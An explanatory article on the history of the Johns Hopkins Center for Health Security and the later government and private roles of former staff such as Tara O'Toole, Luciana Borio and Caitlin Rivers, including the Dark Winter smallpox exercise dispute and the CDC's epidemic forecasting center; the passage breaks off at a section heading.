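# Former Staff of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Their Later Roles

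## The Center and who counts as its former staff

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is a research and policy group in Baltimore, Maryland, that studies epidemics, biological weapons and the risks of new biological technology. D.A. Henderson, the physician who had directed the World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox, founded it in 1998. Former staff have gone on to the Department of Homeland Security, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the White House, Brown University, the research organization RAND and In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that serves US intelligence agencies. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has given the Center close to $50 million, counts the movement of its people into government among the Center's achievements. How many people have made that move depends on who counts as former staff, which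 is hard to decide because the Center has changed its name three times and its host institution twice, and because several hundred people who never worked there can list it on their résumés.

The Center's staff write reports and journal papers, testify before Congress, advise governments, edit the journal *Health Security* and run tabletop exercises, in which participants play officials making decisions in a simulated crisis. The Center's *Our History* describes it as the first nongovernment organization to study how vulnerable American civilians were to biological weapons. Henderson started it with three colleagues: Tara O'Toole, a physician and former assistant secretary at the Department of Energy; Tom Inglesby, a physician who had trained in infectious diseases at Johns Hopkins; and Monica Schoch-Spana, a medical anthropologist.

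Their early work was mostly on biodefense, meaning government preparation for and response to biological attack. The Center gathered outside experts into a Working Group on Civilian Biodefense, which wrote guidance for doctors and health departments on the six main diseases that an attacker might spread. The staff also pressed for more federal money. The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC, 2003) credited them with "a major role" in raising federal bioterrorism funding from $8 million in 1998 to $4.5 billion in 2003. This probably overstates their influence, because the claim comes from a press release by the hospital system that had just hired the group, and September 11 and the anthrax letters of 2001 would have pushed spending up anyway.

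### Four names and two hosts

| Years | Name | Host |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2003 | Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Studies (later "Strategies") | Johns Hopkins University |
| 2003–2013 | Center for Biosecurity of UPMC | University of Pittsburgh Medical Center |
| 2013–2017 | UPMC Center for Health Security | University of Pittsburgh Medical Center |
| 2017 to now | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Johns Hopkins University |

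The confusion comes from the break in 2003. On September 17, UPMC announced that the group would join it on November 1. By all counts nearly everyone went, though the numbers differ a little. A Johns Hopkins spokesman said four full-time faculty members and 16 administrative staff were leaving, according to CIDRAP News' *Johns Hopkins biodefense experts head in new direction* (2003). Russo reports in *Biodefense pioneers to start new Pittsburgh center* that Henderson, O'Toole and Inglesby were leaving with about 20 others. UPMC promised university appointments to eight faculty members, a number that may include part-timers. O'Toole and Inglesby wrote only that "most" of the faculty and staff would come.

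The move to Pittsburgh changed the employer of most of the staff, but hardly anyone had to relocate because the headquarters stayed in Baltimore, with smaller offices in Pittsburgh and Washington. The leaders said that UPMC had made them an unsolicited offer, and that the Center needed to at least double in size and to work directly with hospitals and local health programs. UPMC ran about 20 hospitals and provided an endowment. Henderson also complained that Johns Hopkins was not working closely enough with the Baltimore community to produce a preparedness plan that other cities could copy, according to Government Executive's *D.A. Henderson* (2004).

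Johns Hopkins kept some of its biodefense work. In the same week, its School of Public Health announced an Institute for Global Health and Security to take in the school's remaining programs, according to Bhansali's *Hopkins Biodefense Center staff leaves for University of Pittsburgh* (2003). The University of Pittsburgh's *Top bioterrorism experts join Pitt, UPMC to establish center* (2003) reported that the old center would close after October. Formally, one center closed and another opened, but it seems right to treat the two as one Center here, because the people, leadership and journal carried over and the Center today dates its own history from 1998 without a gap. A biography that mentions only the "Center for Biosecurity" may therefore refer to this institution, particularly if the dates fall between 2003 and 2013. Likewise, an employee who moved from the Johns Hopkins payroll to UPMC's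 in November 2003 had not left the Center. The group returned to Johns Hopkins in January 2017.

### Funding, and the start of work on AI

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) paid for the Center's first year, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation began to contribute in 2000. By the middle of the 2010s the Center relied heavily on federal grants and contracts, with some unrestricted money from UPMC. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, changed that balance, starting with $2.7 million for the Center's fellowship program in October 2016. In January 2017 it gave $16 million over three years, its largest biosecurity grant up to then. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) estimated that this would raise the Center's annual budget from $5.3 million to about $8 million. The grant was partly meant to make the Center more independent. Senior staff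 were spending much of their time raising and managing government money, and Open Philanthropy hoped they would give franker advice if they relied on it less. It gave another $20.2 million over three years in 2019 and $10 million over three years in 2023, bringing the total of the four grants to about $49 million. The Center also continued to receive government money, including a $23.5 million award from the CDC for epidemic preparedness in 2023.

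In the 2017 grant write-up, the funder also said it believed that the Center had made a significant difference by developing people who went on to other roles, "particularly within the U.S. government." It named no one and gave no number, and the Center's staff reviewed the page before publication. On the same page, the funder found "less clear evidence" of the Center's recent influence on policy than of its influence in the years around 2001. The claim about careers is therefore the impression of a well-placed funder, and testing it requires checking the later roles of former staff one person at a time.

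In 2023, a date that also matters for understanding former staff members' careers, the Center began working on the risk that AI systems make it easier to cause serious biological harm. The outputs listed in the Center's *AIxBio* start with its director's testimony to Congress on November 8 of that year and run into 2026. The work focuses mostly on the dangers that AI tools might make it much easier to recreate viruses that are extinct or now exist only in laboratories, and that they might help someone design new pathogens that could start a pandemic.

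Three weeks after the testimony, the Center hosted an off-the-record meeting on the subject for about 50 people, including White House officials and staff of six leading AI companies. In a summary that gave its own views and not necessarily those of the participants, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) called for mandatory practices, reporting and oversight for highly capable models, a legal accountability framework, and a standing forum where companies and government could share information about biosecurity risks. Someone who left the Center before 2023 and later worked on AI is therefore unlikely to have learned the subject in a Center program.

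### The test for former staff

A person counts as former staff if the Center once employed them and they later took a post elsewhere. O'Toole qualifies because she led the Center until 2009 and then left for the Department of Homeland Security.

An employee who takes a temporary government appointment and then returns to the Center does not count as former staff. Caitlin Rivers, an epidemiologist who went to the CDC and came back, is a recent example. The distinction matters because a temporary appointment gives the government the Center's expertise for a while, and the employee returns with experience inside an agency. When someone leaves for good, the Center loses a colleague, and any influence it gains depends on what that person goes on to do and whether they still think much like their old colleagues.

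Fellows are the group most likely to be miscounted as former staff. The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity program, which the Center launched in 2012 with support from the Defense Department, is part-time and has more than 300 alumni, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Fellowship*. *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2025) describes a year with three workshops of several days each for the class of 2026, which has 25 fellows chosen from more than 270 applicants. Fellows keep their jobs during the program. Adejare Atanda, for example, is on the Center's list of 2024 fellows as an employee of the Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, so he did not go there from the Center. The Center's whole staff numbered about 20 in 2003, so including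 300 alumni would leave former staff greatly outnumbered on the list.

The title "contributing scholar" is harder to interpret. The journal's publisher, Mary Ann Liebert, gives Gerald Epstein this title in its *Editorial Board*, with the Center as his affiliation. The title shows a connection to the Center, but not who pays the scholar's salary. A scholar whom another institution employs is an outside contributor and stays off the list, however often the Center's name appears next to theirs. When a biography gives only the title, it is safer to leave the person out until another record shows that the Center employed them.

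### Henderson at Health and Human Services

On November 1, 2001, during the anthrax attacks, HHS Secretary Tommy Thompson named Henderson director of a new Office of Public Health Preparedness. His task was to coordinate the department's agencies in responding to the attacks and to any later emergency, according to CIDRAP News' *D. A. Henderson to direct new Office of Public Health Preparedness* (2001). He gave up the directorship of the Center but took only leave from his Johns Hopkins professorship, according to Elon University, and he had agreed to run the office for just six months. In that time he helped cities plan how to hand out vaccines and antibiotics, and he worked on regional laboratories and on reporting links between hospitals and state health departments, according to KFF Health News' *First Director of HHS Public Health Preparedness Office Resigns*.

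The department was also buying smallpox vaccine. By Henderson's account, no American under 30 had been vaccinated against the disease, and many older people had lost their immunity. Henderson (2001), in *The Science of Bioterrorism*, told a House committee on December 5 that the department had just awarded the vaccine maker Acambis a $428 million contract for 155 million doses, due by the end of 2002. Existing supplies would bring the total to 286 million, enough for every citizen. It is hard to say how much of this was Henderson's doing, because the contract came within about a month of his appointment and officials had probably begun the purchase before he arrived. In its history, the Center gives some of the credit for the stockpile to Dark Winter, its smallpox exercise of June 2001.

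He was clearer about the vaccine, which he wanted to store and not yet use. In an interview for PBS NewsHour's *Battling bioterrorism*, he said that a million vaccinations might cause as many as three or four deaths. At that rate, vaccinating 286 million people could cause roughly 900 to 1,100 deaths. He also thought an attack would be difficult to carry out, because smallpox was harder than anthrax to obtain, handle and spread. The Bush administration later took a middle course and set out to vaccinate 500,000 people, chiefly health workers. Only about 40,000 received the vaccine, according to Government Executive's *Joseph Henderson* (2004), a profile of a CDC official who shares the surname. The country ended up with the large stockpile D.A. Henderson had wanted, but few vaccinated responders. The low turnout among health workers is no evidence that his office persuaded anyone.

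He handed the office to Jerome Hauer in May 2002. Some news reports called this a resignation, but HHS's *THOMPSON NAMES DIRECTOR OF PREPAREDNESS OFFICE* (2002) shows that he stayed on as the secretary's principal science adviser for preparedness. Hauer had belonged to the Center's Working Group, a panel of experts the Center had convened, but membership did not make him an employee. A looser definition of staff that included members would count him as the second head of the office in a row to come from the Center.

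Henderson rejoined O'Toole and Inglesby in 2003 as senior adviser to their center, by then called the Center for Biosecurity of UPMC. He told Government Executive that some things were easier to do from outside government, where he had more flexibility and credibility. His employer was now a Pittsburgh institution instead of Johns Hopkins, but he worked with the same colleagues in the same city as before, although no longer as their director, so his two years in government in Washington count as a temporary appointment.

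### Inglesby in the COVID-19 response

Inglesby, who succeeded O'Toole as director in 2009, also served in government. He worked on the Biden transition team in 2020, then as a senior policy adviser in the HHS secretary's office, and then as national coordinator for testing on the White House COVID-19 Response Team, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Tom Inglesby, MD*. The White House confirmed his testing role on January 12, 2022, and Becker's Hospital Review's *White House selects Johns Hopkins epidemiologist as COVID-19 testing director* described him as on leave from Johns Hopkins.

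He became coordinator when hospitalizations had reached a record and senators had just attacked the administration over the shortage of tests. PBS NewsHour's *COVID hospitalizations reach record high as the White House rushes to ramp* describes the measures he had to explain in public, which were a rule requiring insurers to pay for eight rapid home tests per person each month and a plan to ship 500 million free tests to households that asked for them. The White House also said that national testing capacity had grown from 50 million a month in September to 300 million. That growth came before his appointment, but he may have contributed to it because he had been advising HHS for most of the previous year. The figures don't show how much of the growth, if any, was due to him.

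He was back at the Center by May 13, 2022. The Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health (2022) introduced him on its podcast as the Center's director, returning after work with HHS that had begun in February 2021, and a Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security announcement of May 24, 2022 quoted him welcoming that year's fellows. His roughly fifteen months in the federal response were a temporary appointment and he still runs the Center, so he does not belong on a list of its former staff.

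## From the Center to Homeland Security, the FDA and In-Q-Tel

Tara O'Toole became the Center's director in 2001, went to the Department of Homeland Security in 2009 to run its research, and joined In-Q-Tel in 2014. Unlike Henderson and Inglesby, she did not return to the Center. Luciana Borio, a physician who worked at the Center under O'Toole, worked at the FDA and the White House before joining In-Q-Tel.

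As assistant secretary of energy from 1993 to 1997, before she joined the Center, O'Toole led the Clinton administration's investigation into Cold War radiation experiments on people, according to Physics Today's *O’Toole and Gallagher confirmed by Senate* (2009). She made her name in biodefense at the Center, largely through two tabletop exercises that her critics brought up when she was nominated to Homeland Security.

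### Dark Winter and Atlantic Storm

In Dark Winter, an exercise held at Andrews Air Force Base on June 22–23, 2001, former senior officials played a National Security Council facing a covert smallpox attack. O'Toole played the deputy health secretary who briefed them on the epidemic, and Inglesby gave the medical briefing. The Center and its partners wanted to persuade as well as train. In *Unprepared*, Lakoff quotes the designers as aiming to raise awareness among senior national security experts and prompt them to act.

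*Dark Winter* (2001), a script from the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, has its players meet three times over two fictional weeks in December 2002. It begins with 20 confirmed cases in Oklahoma City, 30 suspected cases in three states and a national stock of 12 million vaccine doses. Six days later there are 2,000 cases in 15 states and 1.25 million doses left. By the third meeting, on December 22, there are 16,000 cases in 25 states, 1,000 people have died and the vaccine has run out. O'Toole then showed the players a projection, labeled "highly speculative" on the slide, of 30,000 cases by early January, 300,000 by January 20 and 3 million by February 6, with a million deaths.

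Atlantic Storm repeated the idea in 2005, with players acting as North American and European leaders. It also began with a covert release of smallpox, this time as a dry powder.

### The dispute over ten infections per case

In May 2009, President Obama nominated O'Toole to be Under Secretary of Homeland Security for Science and Technology. The job came with a research portfolio of nearly $1 billion, about 45 percent of it for chemical and biological defense, according to Security Debrief's *DHS’ New Chief Geek is a Bioterror ‘Disaster,’ Critics Charge*.

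Her most persistent critic was Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons scholar at the University of Maryland, who had attacked both exercises in a 2005 study for the Army War College. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006) summarizes his case. Dark Winter assumed that each smallpox patient would infect ten others, when the historical average was three. Atlantic Storm assumed that terrorists could make and spread dry-powder smallpox, which neither the American nor the Soviet weapons program had ever done.

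The first complaint matters because the assumed rate applies again in every generation of the disease, which gives it an enormous effect. The script's projection starts from 3,000 people infected in the attack. The table shows roughly how many new cases each later generation would bring at three different rates if nothing slowed the spread.

| New infections per case | First generation | Second | Third | Fourth |
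|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| 7 | 3,000 | 21,000 | 147,000 | about 1 million |
| 10 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |

If each case leads to ten more instead of three, the third generation is 11 times as large and the fourth is 37 times as large.

O'Toole answered the criticism under oath at a hearing on June 10, 2009, which the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs published as *Nominations of Hon. Tara J. O'Toole and Jeffrey D. Zients* (2011). She said her team had looked at occasions in the 1960s when travelers brought smallpox into Europe. They kept only winter outbreaks, because an attacker would choose the season when the virus spreads best, and dropped those in which nobody else caught the disease. Six outbreaks remained, with a transmission rate between 9.3 and 17.3. She called a rate of ten conservative because 42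 percent of Americans had never been vaccinated and few doctors had seen a case. She also cited a 2001 article in *Nature* that put the rate between 4 and 12.

The weak point is the selection of outbreaks. Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues (2006), in *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after 1945 and found a median of two new infections per initial case. In 31 percent of the outbreaks, the first patient infected nobody. Excluding those outbreaks raises the average. O'Toole excluded them on the grounds that doctors of the time were good at recognizing smallpox and isolating patients. That reasoning is fair for the first days of a surprise attack, but much less so once the whole country is on alert.

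The same review also partly supports her. The median was 12 in outbreaks that spread mainly inside hospitals, and 15 in hospital outbreaks where doctors missed the first case. In outbreaks that stayed in the community, it was 1, or 4 if the first case went unrecognized. The overall median is also a poor guide to an attack on thousands of people at once, because the total then depends on the mean, which is raised by a few outbreaks with very high rates (the largest was 38). Most people in postwar Europe and North America had been vaccinated as children, so the virus would probably have spread more easily in the United States in 2001.

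Other published estimates mostly fall below ten. Meltzer, Damon and colleagues at the CDC used three in *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* (2001), and described even that as higher than most historical averages. They found that the assumed rate affected the results more than any other number in their model, and that doubling it multiplied the cases after a year more than a hundredfold. *Emergence of oscillations in a simple epidemic model with demographic data* combines several earlier estimates into a range of about three to seven. *Modeling for a Smallpox-vaccination Policy against Possible Bioterrorism in Japan* cites a range of 4.52 to 10.1 and uses 6.87. Ten is therefore at the top of the published range.

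There is some doubt about where the number came from. *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* traces the exercise's epidemiology largely to a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia, which is hard to reconcile with O'Toole's account of six importations in the 1960s. That outbreak mainly struck marginalized Kosovan Albanians with little access to public health services, so a rate taken from it would partly reflect their circumstances. The players also heard a higher number than the one O'Toole defended, because her slides at the first meeting said that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 others. The Center's current web page, *Dark Winter*, says that the inputs used to model the impact were fictional.

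O'Toole also told the senators that the rate "does not change the scenario in any way." This is right for the first two meetings, since every case until then came from the original attack. The vaccine shortage, crowded hospitals and quarrels between states would have been the same whatever the rate. It is wrong for the third meeting, where the players had to decide how to respond to a projection of 3 million cases. The projection also kept the rate at ten through February 6, although, according to the same briefing, 12 million new doses a month were expected from the second half of January. In the outbreaks that Bhatnagar and colleagues could study in detail, isolating patients and vaccinating their contacts always brought the disease under control, although none of these outbreaks had more than 134 cases. A rate of ten seems defensible for the first round of infections but very hard to defend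 for all rounds.

### Terrorists, laboratories and the confirmation

The broader objections to her nomination didn't depend on the rate. Leitenberg thought that terrorists lacked the skill to make biological weapons and that the government was neglecting pandemic flu, a more likely danger. Dark Winter's script partly supports his view of terrorists. In one memo, the fictional FBI advises that producing a smallpox weapon would be far beyond the ability of any known terrorist group without state support. Yet the players had already heard in a briefing that anyone who obtained the virus would face "no major technical problems" in growing and spreading it.

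Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, argued that the response to the 2001 anthrax letters had made another such attack more likely. By his figures, the government had authorized more than 400 institutions and 15,000 people to handle deadly agents since 2001 (Clark, 2009, *New Homeland Security Science Chief Nominee Sparks Debate on Bioterror Threat*). His argument had some force because the FBI had named an Army laboratory scientist as the sender of the letters a year earlier.

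Randall Larsen, who directed a national commission on weapons of mass destruction, answered the critics for her. He said that the worry was "a biologist becoming a terrorist," that biodefense money also improved public health, and that Leitenberg had no security clearance and so could not see much of the evidence. Leitenberg replied that some of his information came directly from intelligence sources and that most of the money did not also benefit public health. Larsen was not neutral, since he had helped design the exercises and had played a part in Dark Winter.

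Senator Susan Collins asked O'Toole about her remark the year before that it was "ridiculous" to think locking up pathogens in laboratories could prevent an attack. O'Toole called the sentence "inartful." She said she favored certification and training for the highest-security laboratories, and that federal registration of the next tier down was worth considering. She defended the exercises, saying she made "no apologies" for advocating stronger biodefense. The committee chairman, Joseph Lieberman, admitted to a bias in her favor and said the dispute looked like an academic debate.

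In the end, Senator John McCain held up the nomination, objecting that O'Toole had not disclosed her work as strategic director of the Alliance for Biosecurity, which the Washington Times had described as a lobbying group. He sent her nearly two dozen questions and let the nomination go ahead once she answered them, though he said in the Congressional Record that he still had concerns. The Senate confirmed her by voice vote on November 4, 2009, according to Security Magazine's *O’Toole Confirmed as DHS Science, Tech Czar* (2009). By then the H1N1 flu pandemic was spreading across the country. Lieberman cited it as a reason to have her in the job, although it was also the kind of natural outbreak that Leitenberg had accused the government of neglecting.

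### Four years at Homeland Security

The directorate she took over had started poorly, and Congress had cut its $1.4 billion budget by 40 percent for fiscal year 2007. Congress had since restored only part of the money. O'Toole told the senators that she would work more closely with the department's operating agencies, write a five-year research strategy, study how communities recover from disasters, and move a little more money into long-term projects. Her model for the long-term projects was DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research. One example she gave was a way to detect drug smugglers' unmanned submersibles.

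She had little money for projects like that. The directorate's budget fell from about $1 billion in fiscal 2010 to $668 million in fiscal 2012, as Congress cut spending generally. In September 2012 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reported that Homeland Security did not know its total spending on research. The auditors found $255 million in research obligations at parts of the department that had not reported any. The problem probably predated O'Toole, but coordinating research across the department was part of her directorate's job.

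Much of O'Toole's public testimony was about biodefense. In April 2010 she appeared before a House subcommittee to discuss biosurveillance, the early detection of outbreaks and attacks (O'Toole, 2010, *Time Counts*). The hearing also dealt with BioWatch, a network of air samplers in American cities. Technicians collect the filters and test them in laboratories, so a warning can come a day or more after a release. Another part of the department, the Office of Health Affairs, ran the network. In 2014, after O'Toole had left, the department cancelled a plan to replace the network with automated detectors.

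In October 2011 she told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that since 2002 the directorate had contributed analyses, standards, laboratory tests and new technologies to the country's biodefense. Most of that period came before her appointment, and the directorate already leaned toward chemical and biological defense when she arrived. Neither the contributions nor the leaning is good evidence that she brought the Center's priorities with her.

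### In-Q-Tel and B.Next

O'Toole left the department in 2013 and joined In-Q-Tel the next year as an executive vice president. In-Q-Tel invests in start-ups whose products might be useful to US intelligence agencies. It looks for technology that can be ready within 36 months, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Tara O'Toole, MD, MPH*. Because it is a nonprofit, it judges an investment mainly by whether the agencies get something they can use.

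Her program there, B.Next, looks for biotechnology that could detect, manage and end epidemics, whether natural or deliberate. It also tries to bring government, companies and universities together around biology and national security, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tara O’Toole, M.D* (2020). Its subject is close to the Center's, but the Center publishes advice for anyone to read, while B.Next evaluates products and invests in some of them. Official biographies describe the program's purpose but contain little about its results, so it is hard to judge how much it has achieved.

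O'Toole continued to advise Congress, testifying to a Senate subcommittee on November 20, 2019, weeks before the first reports of COVID-19, on how the Defense Department could help counter biological threats (O'Toole 2019, *Testimony of Tara O'Toole, MD, MPH*). She gave up the vice presidency in August 2021 and became a senior fellow, according to *Tara O'Toole*, an undated profile from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The profile lists her as still leading B.Next, but she may have left since.

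### Luciana Borio and the FDA

Borio was a senior associate at the Center from 2003 to 2008, when it belonged to UPMC, and then joined the FDA as a medical reviewer. The FDA's *Meet Luciana Borio, M.D., Assistant Commissioner for Counterterrorism Policy* shows that she also advised the Department of Health and Human Services on biodefense from 2001 to 2008. Her government work therefore began before she joined the Center and continued throughout her time there, though the Center may still have helped her career.

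At the FDA she rose to head the Office of Counterterrorism and Emerging Threats, and from 2015 to 2017 she was also acting chief scientist. Her office worked on medical countermeasures, which are vaccines, drugs and tests for use in an outbreak or attack. These are hard to approve in the usual way because researchers can't ethically expose volunteers to anthrax or smallpox to test a drug. For such products the FDA can accept proof of effectiveness from animal studies, along with evidence of safety in people.

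A second route, emergency use authorization, is faster. Once the health secretary declares that an emergency justifies such authorizations, the FDA can allow the use of an unapproved product if it may be effective, its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and no adequate approved alternative is available. Borio's office coordinated this work across the agency, while reviewers in the FDA's drug, vaccine and device centers examined the data.

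Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Luciana Borio* calls her vital to the agency's responses to H1N1 flu in 2009–10, Ebola in 2014–16 and Zika in 2015–16. The profile was written to honor her and doesn't separate her decisions from those of her colleagues. Brooke Courtney, a lawyer and former associate at the Center, also joined the counterterrorism office, as a regulatory counsel.

Borio moved to the National Security Council in 2017 as director for medical and biodefense preparedness. The clearest example of a decision she shaped there is an executive order to modernize flu vaccines, which President Trump signed in September 2019. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Luciana Borio, M.D* says she coordinated the order's development. Most American flu vaccine was then grown in chicken eggs, which takes about six months, and the order directed agencies to promote faster methods. The profile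 also says she coordinated the response to Ebola in West Africa while at the council, but this is probably a mistake, since that epidemic ended in 2016, when she was still at the FDA.

Borio left the White House in 2019, became a senior vice president at In-Q-Tel, where O'Toole already worked, and later moved to ARCH Venture Partners, a firm that invests in biotechnology companies, according to ARCH Venture Partners' *Luciana Borio, M.D*. Her record at the FDA and the White House would have made her an obvious hire for In-Q-Tel even without the Center's network. She also served on President Biden's COVID-19 advisory board during the 2020 transition. Council on Foreign Relations' *Luciana L. Borio* lists an adjunct post at Johns Hopkins that she has held since 2003. The post is in medicine and does not make her current staff of the Center.

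### Fewer posts at the White House

White House jobs in this field come and go with administrations. Borio belonged to the National Security Council's pandemic response team until 2018, when a reorganization under John Bolton, then national security adviser, broke it up. The Biden administration rebuilt the team in 2021. In December 2022 Congress created a permanent White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which opened the following year.

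The second Trump administration left that office almost without staff in 2025, despite the law, and made heavy cuts to the National Security Council in May. Gerald Parker, who led the council's biosecurity work, resigned in July. The White House had far fewer openings for people leaving the Center that summer than it had when Borio arrived in 2017.

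## Caitlin Rivers at the CDC and Jennifer Nuzzo at Brown

Caitlin Rivers and Jennifer Nuzzo, both epidemiologists, continued work they had done at the Center at other institutions. Rivers went to the CDC in 2021 to help found a national center for forecasting epidemics and returned to Johns Hopkins in 2022, so her appointment was temporary, like Inglesby's. Nuzzo counts as former staff because she moved to Brown University in 2022 to start a research center and has stayed there.

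### The case for a weather service for disease

Rivers joined the Center in 2017 from the Army's public health center, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Caitlin Rivers, PhD, MPH*. She and some colleagues had already proposed a federal forecasting center modeled on the National Weather Service, an idea that would later take her to the CDC. At the time, she was a doctoral student helping prepare weekly updates for the Defense Department during the West African Ebola epidemic. A 2020 profile from the Pulitzer Center describes a 2015 White House meeting where she discussed the plan with Dylan George, then a biodefense adviser there. The plan never reached the federal budget. Other people had floated similar ideas since the anthrax letters of 2001, so the idea did not originate at the Center, but the Center gave Rivers several years to work out the details, partly with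 money from Open Philanthropy.

Rivers called the field "outbreak science," meaning the use of models and data analysis to help health officials make decisions during an epidemic. Such models already existed, but in *Outbreak Science Initiative*, Rivers (2018) complained that most of the people who built them worked at universities, had little experience of government or field epidemiology, and helped in emergencies without pay. Health departments often stored data badly and redid routine analyses by hand.

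Ebola was Rivers's main example of both the promise and the problems of epidemic modeling. In 2014 the CDC projected up to 1.4 million cases if nothing changed. Rivers, Chretien and colleagues argue in *Using "outbreak science" to strengthen the use of models during epidemics* (2019) that such forecasts probably sped up the international response. The epidemic ended with fewer than 30,000 cases. Because the projection assumed no further intervention, that total doesn't show it was wrong, but its accuracy is hard to judge. Rivers conceded in 2018 that many other Ebola models had been inaccurate, irrelevant or late.

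The 2019 paper recommended building up modeling between epidemics, putting modelers in regular contact with the officials who use their work, and training them in the field. It cited a survey of 39 flu specialists at three American public health organizations, which found that only about one in five dealt directly with modelers. The sample is small, but the finding fits what Rivers heard in her next project.

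For that project, Rivers, Martin and colleagues interviewed about 25 modelers and officials before COVID-19 and published the results on March 24, 2020, as *Modernizing and Expanding Outbreak Science to Support Better Decision Making*. The CDC's main modeling unit had nine scientists. The National Institutes of Health had once paid a network of university laboratories on condition that they help in emergencies, but dropped that part of the program in 2017. Many of the officials didn't know this and still thought of the network as their backup.

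The report proposed a permanent federal center that would forecast during outbreaks and improve its methods between them. The comparison with the weather service was partly about record-keeping. Meteorologists archive each forecast with the weather that followed, so they know how accurate their forecasts are one day or ten days ahead, but nobody was doing this systematically for epidemics.

The report also described two problems without easy solutions. The center would need a continuing budget, which Congress might not provide, and it was unclear which agency should house the center. The CDC was the natural home, but the Defense Department and the US foreign aid agency also responded to outbreaks and might find a CDC office less useful. The report suggested the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and ran a digital services team for other agencies. Its fallbacks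 were a redesigned university network and a fellowship that would place modelers in the field for two years.

The comparison with weather forecasting is flawed whichever agency is chosen. Disease data reach the CDC from doctors and hospitals through local and state health departments, mostly voluntarily, and in 2022 some of them still used fax machines. People also change their behavior when they hear a disease forecast, which can change the course of the outbreak, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather.

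### How the CDC came to build it

COVID-19 prompted the government to act on the proposed center, which the earlier papers had not done. Rivers proposed the center to a House spending panel on May 6, 2020, and argued for it with George in *Foreign Affairs* and on a podcast series from B.Next, O'Toole's program at In-Q-Tel, where George was by then a vice president. Rivers then worked on COVID-19 policy for the Biden transition team. By late February 2021, Biden had issued a directive to create a weather-service model for epidemics, according to the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health (2021).

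The money came from the American Rescue Plan, the pandemic relief law of March 2021. CDC's *Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics* (2022) dates the start of planning to August 2021 and puts the initial funding at $200 million. The government had chosen the CDC to house the center despite the doubts expressed in the report. The center formally opened on April 19, 2022.

Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist on loan to the CDC, was its first science director. George, who had moved from In-Q-Tel to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and then to the government, ran operations and later became director. Alison Kelly, who had worked on the CDC's budget for years, was deputy director. Rivers was associate director. At the launch, she pressed for better access to data from states and hospitals, according to Johnson (2022).

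Two people who had been advocating a specific proposal since 2015 helped lead the office that carried it out, which is stronger evidence of influence than most careers in this field offer. But Congress funded the office only after a pandemic had shown the need for it, and some version of it might well have been created without them.

### The Omicron forecast

The team's first test came in December 2021, before the forecasting center had officially opened. The Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus had reached the United States, and officials needed to know when it would cause a surge and how large.

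It was fairly clear that Omicron would become the dominant variant. The strongest evidence was its share of cases, which rose from 0.4 percent to 2.9 percent in a week, according to Fortune (2021). That meant the ratio of Omicron to other cases had grown about sevenfold. At that pace, Omicron would make up about 18 percent of cases a week later, 62 percent after two weeks and 92 percent after three.

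The size of the wave was harder to predict. A variant can outgrow its rivals because it spreads more easily in general, or because it infects people whom vaccination or an earlier infection had protected. Either can produce the same rapid start, but immune evasion leaves many more people open to infection. Nedelman (2021), in *Daily Covid-19 case numbers with Omicron 'could exceed previous peaks,' CDC warns*, describes models that varied how easily the variant spreads and how well it evades immunity. In these models, the peak would be lower and come months later if the variant evaded little immunity.

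On December 14 the CDC briefed health officials on two scenarios, a very large wave as soon as January or a smaller one in the spring, but didn't say which was more likely. The following week, the agency said that the data fit the faster scenarios and that daily infections could exceed all previous peaks.

The highest seven-day averages in the table come from *Trends in Disease Severity and Health Care Utilization* (Iuliano, Brunkard and colleagues, 2022).

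| Daily average at its highest | Winter 2020–21 | Omicron, to January 15, 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 250,335 | 798,976 | +219% |
| Hospital admissions | 16,497 | 21,586 | +31% |
| Deaths | 3,422 | 1,854 | −46% |

Deaths trail cases by about three weeks, so the last figure still had room to rise.

The CDC's forecast was right about the timing and the record number of cases, and it gave officials about a month's notice. It was also cautious, because cases that "could exceed" the previous record more than tripled it. Francis Collins, the former head of the National Institutes of Health, had already said publicly that there might be a million cases a day.

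The CDC's figures on the variant's spread were less reliable. On December 20 it estimated that Omicron had caused nearly three-quarters of the previous week's cases, but a week later it revised that estimate down to about 23 percent. The simple extrapolation above would have been more accurate than the CDC's first estimate.

The forecasting center also paid for a study of the severity of Omicron cases, which used hospital records from Kaiser Permanente in Southern California and found that the typical case was milder than with the Delta variant. CDC's *2023 Annual Report* gives December 2021 as the date the results went online, but the researchers appear to have posted their paper on January 11, 2022, near the peak of the wave. Policymakers may have seen the figures earlier.

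Lori Tremmel Freeman, who led the national association of local health officials, called the briefing impressive. But she told Thompson (2022), in *Experts weigh in on CDC's new forecasting center for infectious diseases*, that her first thought was "We're not ready." Rapid tests and treatments were scarce, vaccination was lagging, and a month's warning was too short to fix much of that. The forecast was a team effort, and it is hard to say how much Rivers contributed.

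### The forecasting center after Rivers

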